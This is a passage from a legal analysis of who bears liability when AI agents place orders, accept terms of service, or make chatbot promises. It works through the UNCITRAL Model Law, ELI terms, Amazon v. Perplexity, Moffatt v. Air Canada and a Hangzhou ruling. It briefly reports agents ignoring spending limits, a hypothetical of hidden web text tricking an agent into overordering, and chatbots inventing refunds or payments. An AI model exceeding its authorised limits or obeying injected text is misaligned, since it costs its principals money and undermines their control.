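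Agency law would also change what the office counts as knowing, because it normally treats a principal as knowing facts that its agent knows, if they matter to the agent's duties. If the AI agent had opened a catalogue stating that the supplier doesn't take back orders of more than 500 chairs, the office would count as knowing this even though no employee had read it. DeMott thinks such a rule could simplify litigation, but Mik urges caution because the rule was made for knowledge in human brains. It is hard to show what a model "knows" from its training, although a log can show that an agent opened a catalogue.

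### Agency law as a design brief

Desai and Riedl still use agency law, but as "a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet", and they ask how engineers can meet it. How much an agent may spend then becomes a design problem to solve before the agent buys anything.

Their solution relies largely on APIs, the interfaces through which one company's software sends requests to another's. A supplier's server accepts only requests that follow its rules. The office could, for example, arrange for the supplier to reject any order above 100 chairs from its AI agent. The order for 1,000 would then fail, and no contract would form. The supplier would also no longer need to see the agent's instructions, because the limit would be in its own system.

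Desai and Riedl also want developers to train models in the duties of loyalty that human agents owe, which they find missing from current computer science. An AI agent that ordered extra chairs because the supplier paid the agent's maker a commission would break such a duty even if it stayed under the limit. They also propose that agents explain their actions so that users can correct or prevent mistakes.

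This is the most useful approach for someone building an AI agent, and it addresses the law professor Jonathan Zittrain's fear that an agent told to order pizza might order a thousand. But it does not decide who pays when the safeguards fail. It also doesn't help much if the agent buys by ordinary email, since a supplier's inbox receives whatever the agent sends.

### An objective standard for software without intentions

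Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin address a different problem in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). Many legal rules depend on what somebody intended, so if programs have no intentions, a company might escape those rules by handing the work to a program. They propose judging what the program does by objective standards, such as what a reasonable person would have done, and holding the people and companies that design, deploy and use it responsible.

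The main attraction of Ayres and Balkin's approach is that nobody gets a lighter duty by replacing an employee with software. They were concerned mainly with harms such as defamation, not purchase orders, but their approach fits contract law well because courts already apply an objective test to orders. Under that test, an office whose software orders 1,000 chairs must pay for them if that looked like a normal order for the office.

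The tool view and the objective standard give the same result for the contract itself, but they can differ over who ultimately bears the loss. Under the tool view, how carefully the office used its agent makes no difference. Under a standard of reasonable care, a court might consider whether the office tested the agent before giving it a company card, and whether the maker sold the agent for purchasing while knowing that it often ignored numerical limits. The office would still owe the supplier €40,000, but it might have a better claim against the maker.

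### The UNCITRAL rule on unexpected actions

The American statutes leave attribution largely to other law, whereas the Model Law on Automated Contracting has its own rule. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted the Model Law as a template for national legislation in July 2024, and the General Assembly recommended in December that all states consider it. The Model Law covers systems that operate in a "non-deterministic manner", as most language models do.

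Under Article 7, an automated system's action is attributed according to any procedure the parties have agreed on. If there is none, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The guide that UNCITRAL (2025) published with the law lists factors for identifying this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. In the chair example, all of these point to the office, even if the agent runs on another company's servers. The office cannot avoid attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected, so its second defence fails at this stage.

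Article 8 offers a possible way out. The supplier is not entitled to rely on the order if two conditions hold:

- The office could not reasonably have expected the order.
- The supplier knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the office did not expect it.

The second condition protects an innocent supplier. If the office is a new customer of unknown size, its order for 1,000 chairs gives the supplier little reason for suspicion, so the office pays. The same is true if an outsider hid text on a web page that tricked the AI agent into ordering too much. According to the guide, article 8 covers interference by third parties, but the office must still show that the supplier should have noticed something wrong.

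The first condition may be harder to meet than it looks. During the drafting, participants described an action as unexpected if the party, had it known, would not have made the contract or would have made it only on fundamentally different terms. An order for ten times too many chairs fits that description. But the test is what the office could reasonably have expected, and someone who has read about Mona's ten orders in 48 hours could expect an AI agent to overbuy now and then. This defence will weaken as such failures become better known.

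It is also unclear how a supplier "knows" something when its side of the deal is automated too. For example, its sales agent might write "unusually large order, proceeding" in a log that nobody reads. UNCITRAL considered guidance for inferring a party's state of mind from how its system was designed and put into operation, but left the question to judges.

Article 8 is optional and appears in square brackets in the law. The law's drafters generally thought existing contract law could deal with unexpected outputs and that a special rule might interfere with it. The guide also acknowledges that article 8 departs from the commission's usual practice of having the same contract law apply regardless of the medium.

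The table compares the likely results. It has no column for the objective standard, which matches the tool view here, or for Desai and Riedl's proposals, which are meant to stop the order from being sent.

| What the supplier could tell | AI agent as a tool | Human agency rules applied directly | Model Law with article 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI agent has made large orders before, and the office paid | Office pays for 1,000 | Office probably pays for 1,000, through apparent authority | Office pays for 1,000 |
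| New customer of unknown size, nothing suspicious | Office pays for 1,000 | Supplier may bear the loss on 900 or more | Office pays for 1,000 |
| The office has ten employees and bought two chairs last year | Office may escape, since the order looks like a slip | Office probably escapes the full order | Office escapes if it could not reasonably have expected the order |
| The office had told the supplier about the limit of 100 | Office probably escapes the full order | Office escapes the full order | Office escapes if it could not reasonably have expected the order |

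The main disagreement is over the new customer. In that case, the human rules put the loss on the party least able to prevent it, which makes the tool view more convincing.

### Terms that businesses can write themselves

The Model Law has no force until a legislature enacts it. In a May 2026 stocktaking note, UNCITRAL (2026) lists it as the latest of its six texts on electronic commerce. In *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) write that such legislation will likely take time because legislators have other priorities. In the meantime, they propose clauses that businesses can add to contracts with regular suppliers, or that platforms can add to their terms. The clauses are a joint project of UNCITRAL and the European Law Institute (ELI), an association that proposes improvements to European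 law. The May 2026 version is a working draft that the institute has not approved.

The draft offers three definitions of an "unexpected outcome": an action outside limits written in the contract, an action the parties could not reasonably have expected, or an action that deviates from limits the user set in accordance with the contract. The choice of definition could be worth €36,000 to the office. If the contract used the last definition and included a clause freeing the user from unexpected outcomes, the office would not be bound by the order for 1,000, even if the supplier could not have known about the limit. Article 8 leads to the opposite result. A supplier should therefore insist on seeing the limits or having them in the contract.

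The draft also has four versions of what happens next. In the simplest, the office is not bound. Another lets the office object promptly, after which both parties review the order, but the office then seems to need the supplier's agreement, much as if it were asking for a release. A stricter version requires prompt notice and binds the office if it stays silent.

The remaining version lets the office choose whether to keep the unexpected order, again with prompt notice. This favors the buyer, and the notice requirement is the supplier's only protection. If the price of chairs rises to €50 in the meantime, the office can keep all 1,000 and resell them, and if the price falls, it can reject the order.

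The parties can also list which systems each may use. Under one version of that clause, a business that uses an unlisted system bears the effects of the system's actions, must compensate the other side for resulting losses, and can lose the right to argue in its defence that the outcome was unexpected. A business that changes models, as the Stockholm café did, could trigger these consequences unintentionally.

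### Consumers and the company behind the agent

The chairs are a business purchase, but if a consumer asked for four dining chairs and got 40, the relevant proposal would be the European Law Institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts*. A digital assistant here is an AI-driven application that a consumer uses to make or carry out contracts. The institute's fellows adopted the rules on 15 April 2025 (European Law Institute, *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants*, 2025). The rules are therefore the institute's official position, but they are not law in any country.

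The rules cover more than the UNCITRAL Model Law. They apply to the contract that the assistant makes, the assistant's design, the contract under which a company supplies it to the consumer, and that company's liability to third parties. A business's obligations depend on its size. The Model Law deals only with the parties to the purchase. It preserves any claim that a buyer already has against the company behind the software but does not create one.

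By late 2026, the consumer rules had been used most clearly as a basis for further drafting. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants* describes the joint project as building on those rules. The project runs until November 2026 and is meant to produce terms for both consumer and business contracts.

The provider usually writes the supply contract, and its standard terms commonly offer the software "as is", make the customer responsible for how it is used, and cap what the provider will pay if something goes wrong. OpenAI's December 2024 terms for individual users capped its total liability at the greater of $100 and the fees paid in the previous 12 months. A sole trader paying $20 a month could have recovered at most $240 towards the cost of 900 unwanted chairs. Some countries restrict such caps, especially for consumers, but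 a business can expect to bear most of the loss from a mistaken order.

These terms weaken the argument that courts can simply hold the deployer responsible and let it recover from the maker. The deployer is responsible to the supplier, but it has often given up by contract most of its claim against the maker, the only other company that could have fixed the model.

McCormack and Hoffman argue that agent commerce lacks legal infrastructure. As a claim about whether contracts are valid, this goes too far, for the same reason as Anthropic's similar remark about Project Deal. The argument is stronger if infrastructure includes a standard way for a supplier to check what an AI agent is authorized to buy, and a settled rule on who pays when it buys too much. The ELI drafters are trying to supply such a rule through contract clauses, but these help only parties that already have an agreement, not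 a supplier that receives an email from a stranger's AI agent.

As of early October 2026, no court appears to have ruled directly on whether a principal must honour a contract that its AI agent made. The closest decisions concern chatbots that gave customers wrong information and trading programs that followed fixed rules. In most American states, a judge deciding the case of the 1,000 chairs would have to rely on UETA and ordinary contract law, because there is no precedent on an AI agent that exceeded its instructions. The most likely result is that the office pays, unless the supplier should have realised that the order was a mistake.

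Some businesses accept the cost of their software's mistakes without a court order. Desai and Riedl cite a New York Times report about a company head who used AI tools for customer service. When the software misquoted prices, he honoured the prices it had quoted, and he kept testing it to prevent further errors.

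## Accepting terms of service through a browser agent

An order states a price and a quantity that both sides can see, but most online purchases also come with pages of terms, which the buyer accepts by ticking a box. A browser agent (an AI agent that operates websites through an ordinary web browser) can tick that box without its principal learning that it was there.

Suppose a woman in California wants a kettle:

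1. She types "get me an electric kettle for under $40, delivered this week". She has not yet seen a shop or any terms.
2. Her agent compares several shops and opens one where she has no account.
3. It searches the site, puts a $34 kettle in the cart and fills in her name and address.
4. The checkout page has an empty box beside the words "I agree to the Terms and Conditions". The payment button doesn't work until somebody ticks the box, so the agent ticks it.
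5. The agent pays with her saved card and tells her that the kettle will arrive on Thursday.

As far as she knows, she has bought a kettle for $34. The tick in step 4 may have added other commitments:

| What the tick may add | Effect on the buyer | Way out |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitration | She must take most disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, usually without joining other customers | Opting out within a short period, if the terms allow it |
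| Automatic renewal | Water filters arrive every month, and the shop charges her card $15 each time | Cancelling in the way the terms require |
| A licence over data | The shop may reuse what she or her agent typed or uploaded | Often none |
| A ban on automated access | The agent's visit was itself a breach | Shopping in person from now on, though the shop may still close her account |

If she returns the kettle, she normally gets her money back, but the arbitration agreement and the licence usually remain in force. A company may also invoke an arbitration clause in a dispute that has little to do with the purchase. In 2024 Disney asked a Florida court to order arbitration of a widower's claim over his wife's death after a meal at a Disney resort. It based the request partly on his having signed up for a trial of Disney+ in 2019. Disney dropped the request after public criticism.

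### Notice and assent

Lawyers call the arrangement in step 4 clickwrap, because the buyer accepts by a deliberate act such as ticking a box. With browsewrap, the shop puts a link to its terms somewhere on the site and claims that anyone who uses the site has accepted them. American courts usually enforce clickwrap but rarely enforce browsewrap against someone who didn't know about the terms.

Many pages fall between the two, mentioning the terms in a line of text near a button that has another purpose. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, considered such a page in Berman v. Freedom Financial in 2022. Two women had given their contact details to websites that offered gift cards and free samples. A line in tiny grey type just above a large green "continue" button mentioned terms that included mandatory arbitration. The women later sued over unwanted marketing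 calls and texts, and the court refused to send the case to arbitration.

Unless the user actually knew of the agreement, the court would enforce the terms only if the website gave reasonably conspicuous notice of them and the user did something that unambiguously showed assent. Clicking a button is enough only if the page tells the user that the click means agreement.

A log would record "clicked Continue" for both the page in Berman and a page with a large, clear notice of its terms, but only the second click would be likely to create a contract on those terms. To tell the two clicks apart, a monitor would need a copy of the page, including the words around the button.

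### When only the software saw the page

If the box in step 4 was easy to see and clearly worded, a human shopper who ticked it would have accepted the terms. When an agent ticks it instead, the shop can probably show under UETA and E-SIGN that the click was legally the buyer's. That doesn't settle which terms came with the click, because section 14 of UETA leaves the terms of an automated contract to other law.

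The shop could argue that the buyer had notice through her agent, just as a blind customer has notice of whatever a screen reader reads aloud. But the browser agent did not relay the terms to her.

The court in Berman considered the size and colour of the text because people overlook small grey type. But a program that reads the page's underlying code receives the small type as clearly as the headline. If that counted as notice to the buyer, terms too inconspicuous to bind someone who visited the page in person would bind a buyer who used such a program, and shops would have less reason to make their pages clear.

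Register.com v. Verio (2004), an older case, supports a narrower version of the argument. Verio, a web company, used a program to query Register.com's database of domain owners every day, and each answer came with terms restricting how Verio could use the data. A federal appeals court held Verio to the terms, but its people had admitted knowing about them. The decision is therefore much more useful to a shop whose customer has read the terms at some point than to one whose terms were shown only to a program.

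The shop might argue instead that the buyer's original instruction was the assent. This argument has the advantage of relying on something a human did. People generally know that online shops have terms, so a person who asks software to buy something online can expect rules about delivery and returns. Patel (2026), in *Contracting By Agent*, objects that a standing instruction may show broad permission to buy a kind of product without showing assent to all the terms of the sale. The buyer gave her instruction before the agent had picked a shop, and a shop can change its terms between the instruction and the click. FBT Gibbons' *The Authority Problem* similarly distinguishes technical permission from legal authority. A setting that allows the agent to press "pay" shows what the software can do, but it is weak evidence of what the buyer agreed to.

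The buyer's best reply is that she never assented to the terms. She could also argue that they are unconscionable, meaning that both their content and the way the shop obtained agreement are so unfair that a court should not enforce them. Online shops usually answer a claim of unconscionability by saying that the customer had a chance to read the terms and went ahead anyway. Patel thinks this answer is weaker here because the buyer was "structurally absent" from the page. He also expects judges to remain reluctant to strike out standard terms, which are no more one-sided because an agent accepted them.

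The sale may stand even if a court finds that the buyer did not assent to the terms. The court could hold her to the $34 price and drop the extra terms, since American commercial law has default rules on delivery and defective goods. She might be better off, because standard terms often remove warranties that the law would otherwise give her.

The user's original instruction seems to be the most convincing basis for binding her to ordinary terms, but a poor one for surprising terms. American contract law has a rule that could separate the two, in section 211 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary by the American Law Institute. A term in a standard form is not part of the agreement if the business has reason to believe that the customer would have refused the whole deal had she known of it. A shop that attaches a $15 monthly filter plan to a $34 kettle has reason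 to believe that she would have. Arbitration is a harder case, because so many American companies require it that a buyer can hardly call it a surprise. Not every court applies section 211 strictly, and none appears to have ruled on terms that only an AI agent saw.

The result could depend on where the purchase is completed. Patel argues that if the agent uses the shop's own checkout, the shop can at least say that it presented its terms in a familiar way. If the buyer completes the purchase inside a chat window, the shop may have little control over what she sees. He advises companies to decide in advance which act counts as acceptance and to save the exact terms in force when it occurs.

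The shop may also be worse off if its terms don't bind the buyer, because they limit its liability. Melcher, Culp and Harned, in *Building Responsible AI Agents*, warn developers that a platform may try to remove an agent that can't bind its user to the platform's terms. They suggest showing the user the terms before acceptance, or at least keeping a log and presenting the accepted terms afterwards. Showing them afterwards is much less useful to the buyer, because she would learn about the filter plan only once she already had one.

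### English law

English courts ask whether the seller took reasonable steps to bring its terms to the customer's attention before the contract was made. The customer needn't have read them. In Parker-Grennan v Camelot (2024), the Court of Appeal held an online lottery player to rules she could open through links, because she had clicked to accept them.

*Artificial acceptance* (2026), by the English law firm Cripps, extends this to AI agents. It treats the software as an instrument through which the user acts, so a user whose agent ticks the box is bound by terms she has never seen. The firm's main reason is that a merchant cannot know whether a customer is using an AI system, while the user decides what to use it for. This is persuasive for a shop that sees only an ordinary browser, but less so for one that has approved certain AI agents and can recognise them. The firm also says that users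 are "in full control" of what they use such systems for, which is hard to reconcile with its warning that AI summaries of terms are often wrong.

Other English rules would protect the buyer from the worst terms. A seller must do more to draw attention to an unusually harsh term. The Court of Appeal applied this rule in 1987 when it refused to enforce a photo library's very high fee for late returns. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, an unfair term does not bind a consumer, whether the consumer or an agent accepted it. In England, the shop's ordinary terms would therefore probably bind the kettle buyer, but the buyer might escape the filter plan, much as in the United States.

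Lawyers trained in continental law may start from the user's authorisation instead. Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?*, argues that under European law the user is bound only if the agent acts within a mandate that is enforceable against third parties. If the agent had ignored the $40 limit and bought a $60 kettle, the buyer would probably be bound by the purchase under Cripps' approach. Under Rida's, the shop generally couldn't enforce it unless the buyer had given the impression that the agent had wider authority.

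### What Target asks its customers to accept

The American retail chain Target has tried to settle the question by contract. The 22 March version of its *Terms & Conditions* (2026) has a section on "Agentic Commerce Agents", AI agents that both the customer and Target have approved. Purchases by such an agent "are considered transactions authorized by you". Customers must review what the agent does and promptly report anything outside the permissions they gave it. Target does not guarantee that the agent "will act exactly as you intend in all circumstances". ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded another revision on 10 June, so the current wording may differ.

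Target's wording doesn't make clear whether a wrong order is entirely the customer's problem, although Street (2026), in *You Should Remember This Warning When Using An AI Shopping Agent*, reads it that way. In one sentence, Target treats an agent's actions as the customer's if they fall "within the scope of your approved permissions". A later sentence covers purchases by an agent "that you have authorized" and doesn't mention scope. If a customer approves one kettle and the agent buys four, the first sentence doesn't cover the extra three, but Target could argue that the second does. Target promises that when it evaluates disputes, it will consider the permissions in force at the time, so a customer who has set a specific limit is probably safer than one who has given her agent general access.

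Target's arrangement handles notice better than the anonymous shop's tick box because a customer has to approve the agent herself. Target can point to that approval when it claims that she accepted the rules on agents. She can also revoke the agent's access in her account settings, though this stops only future purchases. According to Street, a Target spokesperson told Business Insider that customers can still return or exchange what an agent buys. For a $34 kettle, this probably matters more than the law on whether the agent had authority to buy it.

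Target bans "an unapproved buying agent", but it also treats anyone who visits through a robot as using the site, and use as acceptance of its terms. A customer who sends an unapproved agent would thus accept the terms and break them in the same visit. After Berman, Target would struggle to prove acceptance from the visit alone, but it could more easily hold a customer to the ban if she had agreed to the terms when she opened her account.

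Target's terms include those listed in the table. They require arbitration for most disputes and exclude class actions. They also give Target a "perpetual, irrevocable" licence over what customers submit, including text typed into search fields and chat tools. An agent that searches for "light kettle for someone with arthritis" could therefore give Target lasting rights over text about its principal's health.

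Street found in May that Walmart and Etsy had not yet mentioned shopping agents in their terms, and that Wayfair's terms had a section on AI features but did not go as far as Target's. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that Street cites, objects to making users responsible for everything their agents do and wants companies to share the liability. The objection is strongest when the user set a clear limit and the agent exceeded it.

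### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon has tried to keep other companies' shopping agents out of its store. In November 2025 it sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser has an assistant that can log into a customer's Amazon account and place orders at her request. Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. The dispute is mainly about access to accounts, and no court in the case has decided whether a purchase made by the assistant is a valid contract.

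On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), she found that Perplexity probably lacked Amazon's authorisation, and that the customers' permission did not replace it. The Ninth Circuit had reasoned similarly in Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), which concerned a company that kept using Facebook members' accounts with their consent after Facebook told it to stop. The court compared Facebook to a bank, which can turn away a customer's friend even if the customer has lent the friend the key to her safe-deposit box.

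Chesney's order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in the protected parts of Amazon's site and required it to destroy the data it had obtained there, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. She suspended the order for a week so that Perplexity could appeal to the Ninth Circuit. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reports that the appeals court then halted the order on 16 March, and it never took effect.

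On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the judges as calling the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges reasoned that, on the evidence before them, customers accessed Amazon through their own computers using Perplexity's tool, so Amazon was unlikely to win its CFAA claim against Perplexity. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary people criminally liable for using an AI agent.

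This reasoning resembles DeMott's view of AI agents as tools, and a shop could cite it to argue that when an agent ticks a box, its user has ticked it. But the judges limited their decision to the meaning of "access" in the CFAA and said they were not creating a new legal regime for AI agents. Their reasoning doesn't imply that a customer has read or agreed to whatever her agent clicks on.

The ruling may leave customers at greater legal risk than before. In a footnote, the judges preserved Amazon's ability to regulate access "via private terms of service for its users". If the customer is the one who enters the site, she is also the one who breaks any promise not to send an AI agent. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users. He worries that everyday browsing will carry serious legal risks if every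 website can set its own conditions of entry, but he also sees the case for backing a site owner that has clearly refused entry.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court rejected the request on 10 September.

Amazon then began to rely more on its contracts with customers. On 20 September it started blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the popup that Muse's users saw, which said that an unauthorised AI agent violates conditions "to which our customers have agreed". This argument doesn't require the agent to have accepted anything, since people who opened accounts themselves will usually have accepted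 the conditions then. The popup also strengthens Amazon's position, because a customer who has read it can't easily claim later that she didn't know about the ban.

The lawsuit has continued. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. On 1 December, Eslinger (2026) reported in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* that a judge had cut parts of the complaint but allowed Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. The August ruling relied on customers reaching Amazon through their own computers, so a version of the assistant that worked through Perplexity's servers might lead to a different result.

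### The Legal Context Protocol

The American Arbitration Association, which runs a large private system for resolving disputes, launched the Legal Context Protocol in June 2026 with the technology company Integra Ledger. According to The Paypers' *AAA and Integra Ledger launch agentic commerce legal protocol*, the two organisations want to close a gap: they say a deal between two AI agents typically has no verifiable terms, no defined jurisdiction and no clear route to a remedy. This applies more to programs buying data or computing services from one another than to the kettle, because the kettle's seller already has extensive terms.

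Under Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard*, a service publishes one file, legal-context.json, at a standard location on its website. The file points to the service's legal terms and has only one required field. An AI agent that visits the shop could find and read the terms before checkout. It could then reject any shop that requires automatic renewal, or tell the buyer about the filter plan while she could still choose another kettle.

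An earlier draft of the Legal Context Protocol also describes how an agent might accept the terms. With "explicit" consent, the counterparty signs a hash of the terms before the transaction. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it changes if anyone alters a word, so both sides can later prove which version applied. This would clearly improve on a log that records only a click, and would provide the record of the exact terms that Patel recommends. However, a signature made by an AI agent proves only that the agent had the signing key, and the buyer may know no more about the terms than if the agent had ticked a box.

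For very small payments, the draft allows "implicit" consent, which requires no signature and is proved by the transaction itself. This is close to browsewrap. It may suit two companies whose engineers have set up the connection and know the rules, but a consumer could object that there was neither the notice nor the act of assent that Berman requires.

The Legal Context Protocol also doesn't establish whether an agent may buy anything. Its website lists consumer authorisation, spending limits and the scope of delegation as the work of other systems, including ones from Visa and Mastercard. A shop could follow the standard and still sell a $60 kettle to an agent with a $40 limit.

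Enforcement is also optional. Legal Context Protocol's *Level 4*, an advisory part of the documents, describes links to arbitration, mediation and escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the seller delivers, but the standard doesn't prescribe any of these. The association has an interest in the outcome because it earns fees from arbitration and the file can direct disputes to an arbitrator. That is a reason to check which remedy a shop has chosen before accepting its terms, though it doesn't make the file less useful to a buyer's agent. The standard makes terms easier to find but doesn't require them to be fair, so a shop could publish its filter plan in the right place and still charge $15 a month for it.

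## Promises made by chatbots: Air Canada and the Hangzhou ruling

The agent that bought the kettle acted for a customer. Companies also use website chatbots to answer customers, and a chatbot may describe a refund or discount that nobody at the company has approved. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay a passenger who had believed its chatbot. A court in Hangzhou, China, later dismissed a claim against a developer whose chatbot had offered a user 100,000 yuan.

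### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. These facts come from *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

The chatbot on Air Canada's website said that the airline offered reduced fares after a death in the family, and that a passenger who had already travelled could still request the reduced rate "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The second claim was wrong. The words "bereavement fares" in the same answer linked to an Air Canada page stating that the policy did not cover requests made after travel.

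Moffatt also phoned the airline that day, and an employee said the reduced fare would be about $380 each way (all amounts here are in Canadian dollars). There is no evidence that the employee mentioned when to apply. Moffatt then bought a ticket to Toronto for $794.98 and, five days later, a ticket home for $845.38.

Moffatt applied for the refund on 17 November, well within the 90 days, and spent much of the winter exchanging emails with the airline. In February Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chat. An Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot, but Air Canada still did not pay.

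Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The phrase "separate legal entity" is his, though some retellings attribute it to the airline. The argument would be strange even for human staff, since companies are routinely held responsible for what their employees tell customers. Rivers held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

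The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation, which covers careless false statements that cause loss to someone who reasonably relies on them. Moffatt had to prove five things:

- Duty of care: Air Canada owed one because it was selling a service to a consumer.
- A false or misleading statement: the chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's actual policy.
- Negligence: Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
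- Reasonable reliance: a customer has no reason to know that one part of a website is accurate and another is not.
- Loss: Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price.

Rivers did not ask whether the chatbot had made an offer or had authority to make one, so the case did not decide that a chatbot can make a contract. News coverage often suggests that it did. For example, Nover writes in *Keeping your promises* that Air Canada "has to honor the promises made by its AI chatbot".

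Damages for breach of contract and for misrepresentation can differ. Contract damages put the customer where they would be if the company had kept its promise, while misrepresentation damages put them where they would be if nobody had misled them. For Moffatt, both came to about the difference between the full fare and the bereavement fare. If the chatbot had offered a free flight instead, a passenger with a contract could claim the whole fare. In a misrepresentation claim, a passenger who would have bought the ticket anyway would recover little, because believing the offer cost them little.

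The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. The damages seem to be $20 too low. The two tickets cost $1,640.36 together, not the $1,630.36 stated in the decision, and Rivers' figures for the reduced outbound flight add up to $464.23, not $474.23.

The decision also has limited weight as precedent. Tribunal rulings do not bind courts, Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. Air Canada relied on terms in its tariff, the document that sets out its conditions of carriage, but did not supply the relevant part, so it is still unclear whether a well-drafted term could have protected the airline. Moffatt's chat took place a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may not have used a large language model. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and Rivers' reasoning does not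 depend on it.

### The Hangzhou ruling

*AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* (Li, 2026) reports that on 29 June 2025 a man surnamed Liang, who was helping a sibling with a college application, asked a general-purpose chatbot about a university. The chatbot gave him wrong information about a campus and repeated the error when he objected. It then offered to pay him 100,000 yuan if its answer was incorrect, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. It conceded the mistake only after Liang gave it the university's admissions information.

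Liang did sue, though for only 9,999 yuan. The court rejected his arguments that the chatbot had misled him and that it had promised compensation.

In a notice dated 29 December 2025, the Hangzhou court announced that its judgment had taken effect, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), an article by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons. Some writers date the ruling to January 2026 because of press reports from that month. Neither side appealed, so the judgment is final. The court had not published it when the lawyers wrote in February, and the reasons are known mainly from summaries.

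The fullest of these is 浙江法治报's *全国首例生成式AI"幻觉"引发侵权之诉* (2026), a report in a legal newspaper from Zhejiang province. In Chinese law a promise binds only if it is somebody's declaration of intent, meaning an outward expression of a will to create legal effects. An AI has no legal personality, so it could not make such a declaration for itself. The court gave four reasons why the offer was not the company's declaration either:

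- Personality: something that is not a legal person cannot serve as the company's messenger, agent or representative.
- Use: the company had not used the model as a tool to set or convey an intention to pay.
- Reliance: neither common expectations nor business practice gave Liang good reason to trust a randomly generated promise.
- Authorisation: no evidence showed that the company had ever indicated that it would be bound by what the model generated.

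The more important reason for the Hangzhou ruling is that the company had not used the model to express any intention of its own. An airline that installs a chatbot to explain its refund rules is using it in roughly that way, so the Hangzhou reasoning gives it less protection. Much of the coverage emphasises that the model isn't a legal person, but this is a weaker reason, because a shop can be bound by its printed price list, which isn't a legal person either.

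Liang's other claim was in tort, the law of wrongs outside contract. The court classified the chatbot as a service rather than a product, so Liang had to show that the company was at fault. The court asked whether the company had screened out illegal content, warned users prominently that answers might be wrong, and used the industry's usual methods to improve accuracy. The company had put warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface. It also used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. The court considered these measures reasonable care.

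Liang also offered no evidence of loss. He said the error had made him miss a chance to apply and incur expenses checking the facts, but the court found that the wrong answer had not affected the decision about where to apply.

Someone else in China received such an offer. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* mentions a security guard whom an AI offered 100,000 yuan for his poetry. The AI proposed a date for signing the contract, but the deal never went through.

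### Do the two decisions conflict?

| | Air Canada | Hangzhou |
|---|---|---|
| Whose chatbot it was | The airline's, on its own website | The developer's, open to questions on any subject |
| Subject of the statement | The airline's own refund policy | A university's campus, then a payment by the developer |
| Was this the chatbot's job? | Yes | Answering the question was, but offering money wasn't |
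| Warnings | None mentioned in the decision | On the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat |
| What the user did as a result | Bought two tickets | Sued |
| Loss proven | $650.88 | None |

If these facts explain the results, each case should come out the same way in the other court. In British Columbia, Liang's claim for misrepresentation would have failed, because he didn't believe the chatbot's answer and lost nothing because of it.

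Liang would probably have lost a contract claim too. Common-law courts can enforce an extravagant promise to pay if it looks serious. In 1892 the English Court of Appeal made the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company pay £100 to a woman who caught influenza after using its product as directed. The company had advertised that reward and said it had deposited £1,000 in a bank to show its sincerity. Liang had only a sentence from a chatbot during an argument, and the developer had never advertised anything of the kind.

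Whether Moffatt would have won in Hangzhou is harder to judge. Moffatt could prove a loss and its cause, and the chatbot was speaking for the airline about its own business. But Moffatt would also have had to show fault, and an airline with clear warnings and ordinary technical precautions might persuade the Hangzhou court that it had done enough. Rivers was stricter with the airline. He saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another, though he had no displayed warning to consider.

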